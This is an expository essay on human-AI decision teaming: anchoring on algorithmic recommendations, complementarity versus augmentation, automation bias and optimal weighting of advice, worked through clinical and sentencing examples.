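# Anchoring on an algorithm's recommendation and the limits of human-AI teaming

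## Taking advice from an algorithm, and what counts as a gain

Many decisions that people used to make alone now start from an algorithm's output. A hiring manager interviews the ten applicants that a program picked out of 500, and a radiologist reads a scan that software has already marked. The person usually makes the final decision, on the theory that humans and machines each detect things the other misses. But people who see a recommendation before they have made up their own minds tend to move toward it by more than the information in it warrants. Psychologists call this anchoring, and it raises doubts about the arrangement because a person who has already moved to the algorithm's answer may have little to add.

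### A doctor and a shortlist

Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023), in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, describe a simple case in which a doctor, Alice, must choose one of n possible diagnoses for a patient. Exactly one is correct. She could use her training and what she has learned about the patient to rank all n from most to least likely, but her first choice would sometimes be wrong. An algorithm also ranks the n diagnoses imperfectly, and it shows her a shortlist of its top k. Alice picks one of those, and the measure of success is the chance that she picks the correct diagnosis.

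Suppose there are 20 possible diagnoses and the algorithm shows Alice k of them. If k is 1, the algorithm has in effect made the decision. If k is 20, Alice decides alone, provided the order of the list doesn't influence her. The interesting cases are in between. If k is 3, for example, the algorithm removes 17 diagnoses and Alice chooses from the remaining three.

In the model, Alice can choose only from the algorithm's list. If the algorithm ranked the true diagnosis fourth, she cannot choose it, however sure of it she would have been. Donahue and her co-authors justify this by assuming that she has too little time to consider every option, which fits a driver facing thousands of routes better than a doctor who is free to reject the whole list. They also assume that the two rankings draw on somewhat different information. The algorithm has a vast store of past records, while Alice has talked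 to the patient, and neither can pass that knowledge directly to the other.

### The forms advice takes

An algorithm's advice can take several forms, including a shortlist. Experiments probably use a single recommendation most often. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered multiple-choice questions in dermatology, then saw one answer from a language model along with the passages it cited, and could keep or change their own answer. In other settings the advice is a number, such as the probability that a tumour is malignant or a house's estimated sale price, and the person settles on a number of their own. Designers often add a confidence level or an explanation to any of these forms.

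In some other arrangements, the human does not make the final choice. In one, which computer scientists call deferral, the algorithm selects which cases to handle itself and which to pass to a person, so only one of the two judges each case. In another, a formula merges two rankings by a kind of weighted vote. The arrangement that matters for anchoring is Alice's, in which a person makes the final choice with the algorithm's output in view.

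Accuracy is only part of the reason for having a person sign off on an AI's recommendation. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, argue that people should sign off on consequential decisions because an AI system cannot bear responsibility for harm. That argument doesn't depend on whether sign-off improves diagnoses, which can be measured separately.

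### Three baselines

Measuring the gain from an algorithm's advice requires three figures: how often the human is right alone, how often the algorithm is right alone, and how often the pair is right. These figures can support two different claims about improvement.

*Augmentation* means that the accuracy of the human with the algorithm (P) is higher than that of the human alone (H). *Complementarity*, which some researchers call synergy, means that P is higher than both H and the accuracy of the algorithm alone (A). A pair either has complementarity or doesn't, and *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) ties it to a particular task, set of cases and way of working together. The same doctor and software can therefore have it in one clinic but not in another.

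Suppose that out of 100 patients, Alice alone would get 70 right, the algorithm alone would get 80, and the two together get 76. Alice gets six more right with the algorithm's help, which is augmentation. But the hospital would have got four more right by using the algorithm's first choice every time, so there is no complementarity. The pair would need to get at least 81 right for that.

Augmentation is easy to achieve when the algorithm is the better judge. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that a person can achieve it by always following the advice, which leaves open why the person is needed. Alice would rise from 70 to 80 this way without contributing anything. This is partly why the stricter test came into wide use. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) observed that earlier studies had credited explanations with improving human-AI teams only in settings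 where the AI alone beat either the human or the best team.

Real studies often produce results like the 70-80-76 example. A randomized study by McDuff and colleagues, reported in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), closely resembles Alice's problem. Twenty internists listed up to ten candidate diagnoses for 302 published cases. Their lists included the correct diagnosis 44.4 percent of the time without the model's help and 51.7 percent with it. The model's own lists did so 59.1 percent of the time. The physicians in the dermatology study improved from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, a large gain, but were still no more accurate than the system advising them. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern on average across published experiments.

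Complementarity does occur, though. In an experiment on managing stock, *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports an average score of 0.534 for people working with a language model, against 0.484 for the better of the two alone, a gain of about 10 percent. (The "human alone" in that comparison already had the output of a conventional optimization method to work from, so the baseline was not an unaided person.)

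### Why a second judge can help at all

A judge who is right 70 times in 100 can still help one who is right 80 times, if her mistakes fall on different patients. The table splits the same 100 patients in two ways. In both columns, Alice gets 70 right and the algorithm gets 80.

| Patients for whom | Mistakes unrelated | Alice right only where the algorithm is right |
|---|---|---|
| both are right | 56 | 70 |
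| only the algorithm is right | 24 | 10 |
| only Alice is right | 14 | 0 |
| both are wrong | 6 | 20 |

In the first column, the algorithm would misdiagnose 14 patients whom Alice would diagnose correctly. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe could get 94 right. In the second column, even that person could get only 80 right, the same as the algorithm alone. We can't tell from the individual accuracies which column we are in.

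Even in the first column, the gain depends on how Alice settles disagreements. Suppose the algorithm recommends a single diagnosis, and the answer stands when the two agree. They agree on the right answer for 56 patients and disagree on 38, with the algorithm right on 24 of those and Alice right on 14. If she defers to the algorithm in six out of ten disagreements, regardless of who is right, she will gain 14.4 of its 24 correct answers and keep 5.6 of her own 14. The pair will then average 56 + 14.4 + 5.6 = 76, the figure given earlier. If she defers with probability y, the pair averages 70 + 10y, which ranges from Alice's accuracy to the algorithm's. To beat the algorithm, she has to defer selectively. For example, if she follows it on 20 of the 24 disagreements where it is right and keeps her own view on 9 of the 14 where she is right, the pair scores 85.

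*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves the general version for yes-or-no judgments. If the algorithm is more accurate than the human, and the pair always keeps an answer they agree on, then the pair beats both members exactly when the human's overrides of the algorithm are right more often than wrong. In the last example, Alice overrides the algorithm 13 times and is right 9 times and wrong 4 times, so the pair gets 80 + 9 − 4 = 85 right.

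They then count such cases in data from seven clinical studies in which clinicians gave their own answer first. In a study of heart traces, clinicians who kept their answer when a simulated AI disagreed were right 71 times and wrong 102 times. Their accuracy was 0.59 alone and 0.66 with the AI, which scored 0.70 by itself. In a study of spinal X-rays, orthopaedists who kept their answer were right 45 times and wrong 9 times. Their accuracy was 0.79 alone and 0.88 with the software, which scored 0.78 by itself. Only seven orthopaedists took part, so the size of that gain is uncertain, but the contrast between the two studies is hard to attribute to the algorithms' accuracy, which differed by only 0.08.

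The best evidence on how much the mistakes of doctors and machines differ in practice comes from *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025). The study used more than 40,000 diagnoses that physicians had entered on an online platform for 2,133 written cases. It also asked each of five language models for the five most probable diagnoses in every case. The models' lists omitted the correct diagnosis in 34 to 54 percent of cases, depending on the model. In those cases, an individual physician named it 30 to 38 percent of the time, most often in first place. When a physician missed the correct diagnosis, the models listed it 31 to 51 percent of the time.

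A formula then merged the lists, giving more weight to diagnoses near the top and to sources with a better record. One physician combined with one model did better than either alone, although most of the models outscored the average physician. Models also agreed with each other more than they did with physicians, especially when wrong, so combining a model with a physician helps more than combining it with a second model. Statisticians had long known that combining diverse judgments improves accuracy, and *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) had already extended this finding to people paired with image classifiers. The five models in the diagnosis study, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old, and physicians presumably have less to add to their successors' answers.

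Sometimes there are no cases that the people get right and the algorithm gets wrong. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* sorted 40 cases by whether most intermediate physicians, most senior physicians and the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 got them right before the physicians saw any of the model's output. All three were right on 16 cases, only the model on 13, the model and the senior physicians on 7, and none of them on the remaining 4. Because the physician results are majorities, individual doctors may still have been right on some cases the model got wrong. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) found a milder version of this limit. Its teams beat both members by only 3 to 4 percent, which it attributes to there being few cases that only one member could handle.

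So we can't assume that a human and a machine complement each other just because they are different kinds of thing. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) adopts the advice of earlier work by Rastogi and colleagues to name the concrete source of the difference, such as information that only one side has. For Alice, that source is the conversation with the patient.

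### The harder baseline, and the question

The algorithm alone has become a much harder baseline to beat. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), leading models now score higher than most physicians on structured clinical evaluations, though nearly half of clinical AI studies still use simulated cases. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) find that models are overtaking experts on well-specified tasks in several other fields, though people are still ahead on some kinds of work. If an algorithm is right about 95 of 100 patients, Alice can correct at most five errors, and she can introduce new ones by overruling it on the other 95. Donahue (2023), in a plain-language summary of *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, wrote that complementarity would probably be extremely hard to achieve wherever algorithms already outperform people.

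The analysis so far has also assumed that Alice judges independently, which she may not. Her 14 patients were ones she would diagnose correctly without seeing the algorithm's output. The physicians on the online platform had judged that way, and a formula did the combining. Alice, however, sees the algorithm's shortlist first, and for those 14 patients the diagnosis at the top is wrong. If it sways her, she will make the same mistakes as the algorithm, and the second column of the table will apply instead of the first.

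Her own record may improve while this happens, because the same influence moves her toward the correct answer on the 24 patients where the algorithm was right and she would have been wrong alone. Anyone who compared that record only with her unaided one would see a success. The central question is how much of the benefit of a second judge remains after the algorithm has influenced her.

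## Anchoring in human judgment

The experiments that gave anchoring its name used numbers that carried no information about the answer. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. They asked participants whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked them to estimate that percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who saw 10 and 45 percent among people who saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

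The starting number can also come from a person's own incomplete calculation. The same article reports that high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 in the group that saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 in the group that saw the same numbers in ascending order. Both were far below the correct answer, 40,320. The students had presumably multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated from there.

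### Lawyers and loaded dice

People who guess at UN membership know little about the subject and have nothing at stake. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack tested anchoring on legal professionals in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006). Junior lawyers read the file of a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time and the relevant passages of the German penal code. Each lawyer then rolled dice to produce the prosecutor's sentencing demand and wrote the result on the questionnaire. The researchers had loaded the dice so that the demand was always either three or nine months. The lawyers said whether it was too low, too high or just right, and then chose a sentence themselves.

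Participants who had rolled the higher number gave longer sentences. Kahneman, in a passage quoted on the site Quotewise, puts the averages at 8 months after a nine and 5 months after a three. He also describes the participants as judges with more than fifteen years on the bench, which seems to be a mistake. Englich's 2006 review of her own group's research, *Blind or Biased?*, describes them as junior lawyers with their first experience of criminal cases. A companion experiment used practising judges and prosecutors, with thirteen years' experience on average. The researchers simply told them that the demand was random, but it still influenced their sentences.

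After sentencing, 79 percent of the participants who rolled dice said the number had been irrelevant to their decision. Experience didn't reduce anchoring in the group's other studies either. The anchor shifted the judgments of criminal law specialists as much as everyone else's, though the specialists were more confident in theirs. Their confidence was unrelated to the size of the shift.

One of these studies resembles Alice's situation because its participants' job is to supply a second view. Defence lawyers read a rape case in which the prosecutor demanded either 12 or 34 months, and then recommended a sentence themselves. They recommended longer sentences after the higher demand. None of them reported trying to accommodate the prosecutor, and several described strategies for doing the opposite. When judges later saw both the prosecutor's demand and the defence lawyer's recommendation,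 most of the prosecutor's influence on the sentence came through the defence lawyer's recommendation.

### Measuring the pull

A gap of 20 percentage points and a gap of three months are hard to compare. In 1995 Jacowitz and Kahneman proposed a measure that puts them on one scale, now known as the anchoring index:

anchoring index = (median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

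The index is 0 if the anchor made no difference and 1 if the two groups' estimates differed by as much as the anchors did. For the wheel, the estimates differed by 45 − 25 = 20 points and the anchors by 65 − 10 = 55, so the index is 20/55, or about 0.36. For the dice, using averages instead of medians, it is (8 − 5)/(9 − 3) = 0.5. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack report in *Anchoring effect* that judges gave sentences almost 8 months longer after a demand of 34 months than after one of 12, although they knew that the "prosecutor" was a computer science student. The index there is again roughly 0.36.

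Jacowitz and Kahneman also standardized the choice of anchors. They first had a separate group answer the questions without any anchor, then used the 15th and 85th percentiles of those answers as the low and high anchors. This made the anchors about equally extreme for every question, so the researchers could pool the results.

The index describes groups, so it can hide very different individual behaviour. The dice averages would come out at 8 and 5 months if every lawyer took half the number rolled and added three and a half months, but also if half the lawyers copied the number and the other half judged independently of it and gave seven months.

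### Why a number has this effect

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust, but stop too soon. In Epley and Gilovich's later account, a person checks whether the current value is plausible, moves a little if it isn't, and repeats this until a value seems plausible. Someone who finds anything from 25 to 45 percent plausible would therefore stop at 45 when coming down from 65, and at 25 when coming up from 10. If this is right, interrupting people early should leave them closer to the anchor. Englich objects that people have no reason to adjust away from an anchor that already seems acceptable, yet such anchors affect estimates too.

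Mussweiler and Strack proposed that the anchor changes which facts come to mind. A lawyer deciding whether nine months is too much considers whether it could be right, and so recalls facts that would justify it, such as the eleven earlier thefts. Those facts are still fresh when the lawyer sets the sentence. This account, called selective accessibility, predicts that facts fitting the anchor come to mind faster. In a variant of the dice study, legal experts sorted words as incriminating or exculpatory after the roll, and they sorted the incriminating words faster when the roll had been high. The account also explains why expertise doesn't protect against anchoring, since experts have more facts to recall in support of any number.

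Other teams have since failed to reproduce some of the central results for selective accessibility. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, consider it falsified.

A more forgiving explanation is that adjusting takes time and effort, and a sensible person stops when further adjustment is no longer worth it. *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* (Collins, 2025) gives the example of pricing a four-bedroom house by starting from what the three-bedroom house next door sold for. That is a reasonable start, even if the buyer then adjusts slightly too little. On this view, anchoring should increase when time is more valuable and decrease when mistakes matter more. Lieder and colleagues found in 2018 that people did rely more on anchors when time was more valuable, but their task was unlike the usual ones, and Röseler and colleagues doubt that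 it measured anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman's payments for accuracy should have weakened the effect but didn't, although the payments may have been too small.

### A test under time pressure

Röseler and colleagues set out to test the first of these explanations strictly, which meant turning it into a formula. They assumed that a person moves away from the anchor in steps of equal size, with pauses of equal length between them, up to some maximum number of steps. After time *t*, the distance covered is

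⌊*t* ÷ pause⌋ × step size, as long as *t* is less than maximum steps × pause,

and maximum steps × step size from then on. (The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number of steps.) Suppose someone starts at 65 and comes down 5 points every 2 seconds, for at most four steps. With unlimited time she reaches 45. If she has to answer after 5 seconds, she has taken only two steps and says 55. So less time should mean more anchoring.

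They ran four preregistered studies with 898 people in all, varying the task, the way of answering and the time allowed.

| Task | People | Time allowed | Did estimates move toward the anchor? | More so with less time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River lengths, typed in | 180 | 2 minutes in total, or no limit | Yes, strongly | No |
| Distances between cities, clicked on a scale | 290 | 4 to 22 seconds each | No, they moved away from it | No |
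| Number of letters in a grid, choice of two answers | 60 | 1 second, or no limit | No clear effect | No |
| General-knowledge numbers, typed in | 368 | 7 seconds each, or no limit | Yes, strongly | No |

In the river study, people saw either half or twice each river's true length as a hint, or anchor. The rivers with high anchors had about the same true lengths as those with low anchors, but without a time limit, people's estimates for them were on average 1,507 km longer. With a time limit, the difference was 1,629 km, and chance could easily produce the extra 122 km. Across all four studies, the correlation between time pressure and the strength of anchoring was 0.02, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

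The two studies with typed answers provide most of the evidence here, because the other two produced no ordinary anchoring that time pressure could strengthen. In the last study, people under time pressure took 4.2 seconds on average, compared with 9.9 for the rest, and the anchor shifted both groups' answers about equally. People in a hurry might still adjust faster instead of stopping earlier. Röseler and colleagues conclude that the model is wrong in its present form, and suggest dropping the assumption that people adjust in one direction only. Someone might overshoot and come partway back. The result also casts some doubt on the idea that people stop early to save time, though a deadline isn't quite the same as a penalty for each second spent.

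The letter-counting study bears on Alice more directly than the others. Its participants chose between two answers, the true number and a wrong one nearer the anchor, as Alice chooses from a list of diagnoses. They did not pick the wrong answer significantly more often when they had seen an anchor. With 60 people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, results from people typing numbers may not carry over to a choice from a shortlist.

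### When the number is evidence

A more basic objection to calling Alice's problem anchoring is that she should move toward the algorithm's answer. The algorithm has been right about most of its past patients, whereas a wheel of fortune has no connection with the United Nations. Even in the laboratory, people may take a number in a question as a hint because they assume the experimenter had a reason for choosing it. That can't explain the effect of the dice, but it could explain much of the effect when the number comes from a competent source.

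Collins makes this objection to an experiment that Rastogi and colleagues published in 2022. Online workers were shown a model's prediction and asked to predict whether students would pass a class. The researchers told them that the model was 85 percent accurate and chose training examples that matched that figure, but in the main task its accuracy was around 60 percent. Where the model was wrong, workers who saw its prediction did worse than workers who didn't, and the researchers attributed this to anchoring bias.

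But a worker could follow the model into all its mistakes and still have used her information well. Suppose she would be right about 60 students in 100 on her own, and her mistakes are unrelated to the model's. If the model were 85 percent accurate, as she had reason to believe, it would be right and she wrong on 34 of those students, while she would be right and it wrong on only 9. She should therefore side with the model whenever they disagreed, unless something about the case gave her reason not to. Collins adds that the workers who saw predictions also did better wherever the model was right, and that in the versions of the task where people followed fewer wrong predictions, they also followed fewer right ones.

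His objection is a good reason to apply the definition of anchoring strictly and count only movement beyond what the information warrants. If an algorithm's record justifies moving an estimate 30 percent of the way to its answer, and a person moves 50 percent, the anchoring is the extra 20 points. The wheel justifies no movement, so any movement toward its number counts. If the record justified moving 80 percent, a person who moved 50 percent would have used the advice too little. Following a wrong recommendation is therefore not enough to establish anchoring.

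Collins goes further and argues that people usually give algorithms too little weight. He reanalysed data from an experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which some participants could change ten of a model's forecasts, and found that their changes made the forecasts worse. He may be right about many such tasks, but people could make poor use of good advice and still be unable to disregard bad advice. Testing this requires experiments in which we know how far participants are justified in changing their answers.

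### Isolating the surplus

*On the inability to ignore useless advice* (Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2017) reports four experiments in which the researchers told participants that the advice was useless. Participants' estimates moved toward it anyway, although research on advice-taking had usually found that people use advice less than its quality deserves. Some participants might have used it on purpose, perhaps because they didn't quite believe the description, but the effect remained after the researchers controlled for intentional use. The involuntary part of the movement did not depend on how good the advice was.

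That last result helps reconcile Collins's view with the older experiments. If all advice moves people involuntarily by about the same amount, that movement is pure error when the advice is useless. With good advice, it may only partly offset a person's deliberate reluctance to listen, so she may still move less than she should. People also seem to respond to the quality of advice. Researchers who study anchoring in judges, writing on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, cite work by Valerie Hans and Valerie Reyna suggesting that meaningful, reasonable anchors influence people more than misleading ones.

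People who follow an arbitrary number labelled as an algorithm's advice may do so because they trust the label, so their response isn't necessarily anchoring. In *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets*, Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues (2025) had an algorithm open a market game with production advice that was arbitrary and far too high. Players who saw the advice produced more in the early rounds than players without advice. They knew the algorithm would "pick an initial value", but nobody had told them the value was useless, so some may have thought they had good reason to follow it.

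Testing for anchoring on useful advice requires a different design, in which only the order changes. One group sees the recommendation and then answers. Another group answers first, sees the same recommendation, and may revise. Both groups end up with the same information, so the information can't explain a difference between their final answers. Englich describes a courtroom experiment that used the same logic, with two sentencing demands in place of a recommendation and a first judgment. The defence always asked for one month, and the prosecutor asked for either three or nine months. The higher demand led to longer sentences when the prosecutor spoke first, but the prosecutor's demand had no detectable effect when the defence spoke first.

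If final answers differ between people who answer before seeing the advice and people who see it first, then order matters, but the difference doesn't show which group gives the advice closer to the right weight. People who answer first may anchor on their own answers. To tell whether people rely too much on the advice or too much on their own answers, an experimenter also has to know how accurate the person and the adviser each are.

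The classic anchoring experiments and most experiments on advice probably differ mainly in where people start. In the wheel-of-fortune experiment, people start from a number they are given and move too little away from it. In a typical advice experiment, they start from their own estimate and move too little toward the adviser's, which is why researchers measure the weight of advice from that first estimate. The last of the four time-pressure studies, in which anchors had a large effect, falls in between. It presented each anchor as another participant's answer but did not ask for a first estimate. Röseler and colleagues describe it as conceptually similar to an advice experiment.

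If people tend to stay near the first number they see, they could give the same recommendation too much weight when they see it at the start of a task and too little when they see it later. Alice sees the algorithm's shortlist before she ranks the diagnoses herself, so she is likely to give it too much weight.

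## Automation bias, advice weighting and how much reliance is right

A person can follow bad advice without anchoring on it. She may never have looked at anything else, or she may have looked, disagreed and gone along because overruling the software would be hard to defend. The wrong answer is the same in each case, but preventing it requires different measures.

### People who stop checking

Research on *automation bias* began with aircraft cockpits. In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, working with NASA, used the term for errors people make because they rely on an automated aid's output, or lack of output, instead of checking for themselves. A commission error means following a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite contradictory information. An omission error means missing a problem because the aid didn't report it.

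In an experiment described in Skitka's *Automation*, 80 students used a simple flight simulator. They steered with a joystick while watching a map and some gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge went into its red zone. Half also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong, but said the map and gauges never were. Of the 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

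Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though the correct reading was on the screen. Even so, they did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events where the aid worked and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. The aid alone was right on 88 events, so the pair did almost exactly as well as the aid, although someone who read the instruments every time could have got all 100 right.

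Excessive faith in the aid doesn't explain this very well, because the students on average thought its instructions were right about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94. Those who made the most errors did tend to agree that the aid had let them off-load responsibility for the task.

Skitka wanted to know whether people had read the gauges and disbelieved them, or hadn't read them at all. She asked 70 other students to imagine flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other engine failing. They chose between the two sources 18 times, and each time they were told how reliable both were. They generally sided with the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had mostly failed to check. But an imaginary emergency with stated reliabilities is very different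 from a real one, and in later experiments some people did look at a contradictory reading but didn't take it in. Anchoring differs from a failure to check because an anchored person may examine all the evidence and still end up too close to the number she saw first.

Another of Skitka's simulator experiments tested several remedies. Adding a second crew member made no reliable difference. Neither did telling people that they must verify the aid's instructions or displaying the word "Verify" with each one. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but had no effect on omission errors.

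The EU AI Act relies on a similar kind of warning. Its Article 14, on human oversight of high-risk systems, names automation bias and, as *Automation bias in the AI Act* explains, requires providers to enable awareness of it. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, an amendment has postponed the article's application to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

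### Too much reliance and too little

Many researchers now use "automation bias" more loosely. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, Romeo and Conti (2025) define it as a tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. They call reliance appropriate when people use the automation where its information is accurate and avoid it where it isn't. Nobody can do this in every case without knowing in advance which advice is wrong, so even a doctor who uses an algorithm as well as possible will sometimes over-rely on it.

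The opposite problem, *algorithm aversion*, is a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it performs better than the alternative. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, which summarizes 39 papers in *Management Science*, gives several examples. Ride-sharing drivers were less likely to go where an algorithm sent them if the advice contradicted their own experience of the place. In a hiring experiment with 754 managers, only 34 percent delegated to an algorithm, but 50 percent did after learning how good their own choices had been.

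The evidence for a general dislike of algorithms is mixed. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. They cite experiments by Dijkstra and colleagues in which people were more willing to accept the same argument when it was labelled as coming from an expert system rather than a person, and still preferred the system's output after seeing it make mistakes.

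Part of what looks like algorithm aversion is probably a general tendency for people to give their own view too much weight, whoever the adviser is. Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people moved too little toward an AI's confident predictions, more because they were overconfident in their own information than because they doubted the AI. The hiring experiment fits that explanation, since the managers who began to delegate had learned something about themselves without learning anything new about the algorithm.

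| Term | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Anchoring | She moves further toward the advice than the information in it warrants |
| Automation bias | She makes errors with the aid that her own checking would have prevented |
| Over-reliance | She follows advice that is wrong |
| Under-reliance | She rejects advice that is right |
| Algorithm aversion | She avoids an algorithm that does better, because it is an algorithm |
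| Discounting of advice | She gives any adviser less weight than the adviser's accuracy justifies |

These terms are harder to apply than the table suggests. Suppose Alice, the doctor with the shortlist, accepts the algorithm's top diagnosis without looking at her notes, and it is correct. Because the advice was right, she hasn't over-relied on it or made an error that could count as automation bias. But she would have accepted a wrong diagnosis just as readily, and this habit only becomes visible over many patients, including some for whom the algorithm is wrong. Even then, the habit harms her patients on balance only if her checks would have corrected more mistakes than they introduced.

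Suppose that software marks nothing on a scan and the radiologist misses a tumour. This is an omission error if the lack of a mark led her to look less carefully, but she might have missed the tumour anyway, and we can't tell which from a single scan. Skitka's experiment allowed a comparison because half the students faced the same events without the aid. They missed 0.18 events on average, while students with the aid missed 2.44, so about 0.18 of those 2.44 misses would have happened anyway.

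A doctor might put a patient's risk of disease at 10 percent, see an algorithm's estimate of 40 percent, and settle on 20. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the doctor looks over-reliant in hindsight, because the advice moved her the wrong way. But if the algorithm's record justified an estimate of 30 percent, she gave the advice too little weight. And if a colleague's estimate of 40 percent would have moved her just as little, aversion to algorithms isn't the reason.

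### The weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far someone moved. They record an estimate before and after the advice and calculate

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. The doctor who went from 10 to 20 percent after seeing advice of 40 percent gave that advice a weight of 10/30, or one third. Moving to 30 percent would have been a weight of two thirds. The weight is below 0 if someone moves away from the advice and above 1 if she overshoots it. It is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate.

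To judge whether a weight is too high or too low, we need to know the best one. Let *h* be the human's own estimate, *a* the algorithm's, and *w* the weight on the algorithm, so that the final estimate is (1 − *w*)*h* + *wa*. Suppose that neither tends to be too high or too low, that their errors are unrelated, and that the typical sizes of those errors (their standard deviations) are σh and σa. The average squared error of the final estimate is then

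(1 − *w*)²σh² + *w*²σa²

Raising *w* reduces the part of this that comes from the human and increases the part that comes from the algorithm. The total is smallest when the two effects balance, which happens when (1 − *w*)σh² = *w*σa². Solving for *w* gives the best weight:

*w\** = σh² ÷ (σh² + σa²)

If the human and the algorithm are equally accurate, the best weight on the algorithm is one half. If σh is 4 and σa is 3, the best weight is 16/25, or 0.64. The average squared error is then 0.36² × 16 + 0.64² × 9 = 5.76. The standard error is its square root, 2.4, which is lower than the human's 4 and the algorithm's 3.

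| Weight on the algorithm | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 0 (human alone) | 4.0 |
| 0.28 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.64 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 |
| 1 (algorithm alone) | 3.0 |

Every weight between 0.28 and 1 gives a better estimate than the algorithm alone. A person who moves much too far toward the algorithm's estimate, to 0.9, still improves on it, and only adopting it completely removes the gain. By contrast, when Alice and the algorithm disagreed about a diagnosis, deferring at any fixed rate gave an accuracy somewhere between hers and the algorithm's. Diagnoses can't be averaged the way numbers can, so their errors could not partly cancel as an overestimate and an underestimate do.

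The calculation depends heavily on unrelated errors. If the errors have a correlation ρ, the best weight becomes

*w\** = (σh² − ρσhσa) ÷ (σh² + σa² − 2ρσhσa)

With the same error sizes and a correlation of 0.75, the best weight on the algorithm's estimate is 7/7, or 1. The human should then adopt that estimate, because her own contains nothing that would improve it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) likewise ties the value of an AI's advice to the information it adds beyond what the human already has.

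People don't seem to allow for this overlap. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a working paper by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, who found that radiologists gave an AI's information too little weight relative to their own and ignored the correlation between the two. The second mistake can offset the first, because someone who ignores the overlap treats the AI's agreement as independent confirmation when it may rest on the same evidence.

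Anchoring also makes the two estimates overlap. Suppose someone sees the algorithm's number first, and the estimate she considers her own is already halfway between that number and the one she would have reached alone. If she then gives the algorithm a weight of 0.64, its true weight is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.82, because she has counted it twice. Her standard error rises from 2.4 to about 2.6. The weight-of-advice formula would still give 0.64, because it starts from her already shifted estimate.

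### Why the best weight changes from case to case

A single best weight makes sense only if the reliability of the human relative to the algorithm is about the same in every case. It varies when the human sometimes has information that the algorithm lacks.

Suppose a shop's algorithm forecasts sales of 100 umbrellas next week, which is the right figure for an ordinary week. The manager is worse at judging ordinary sales and would guess 120. But she also knows when there will be an outdoor festival, which adds 40 sales and which the algorithm doesn't account for. In an ordinary week, she should adopt the algorithm's forecast. In a festival week, sales will be 140 and her own guess is 160, so the best weight on the algorithm's 100 is one third. If she always splits the difference, she will forecast 110 in the ordinary week, when she should have relied on the algorithm more, and 130 in the festival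 week, when she should have relied on it less.

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, found that people tend to average their own prediction with an algorithm's at a roughly constant weight, whether or not their private information is valuable. They call this naïve advice weighting. In an online experiment where participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's predictions available, it increased their prediction error by 20 to 61 percent.

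The finding makes it hard to say that people generally rely on algorithms too much or too little. The same manager does both in different weeks, and the average weight she gives the algorithm's advice, one half, could look sensible.

In a second experiment, the researchers told people which inputs the algorithm used, and prediction error fell by 25 percent. A manager who knows that the forecast leaves out festivals can tell when to depart from it. In a third experiment, the researchers steered people away from averaging and had them use only their private information to decide how far to deviate from the forecast, which reduced error by 34 percent. With this method, the manager would start from 100 and add 40 for the festival, without using her poor guess about ordinary sales.

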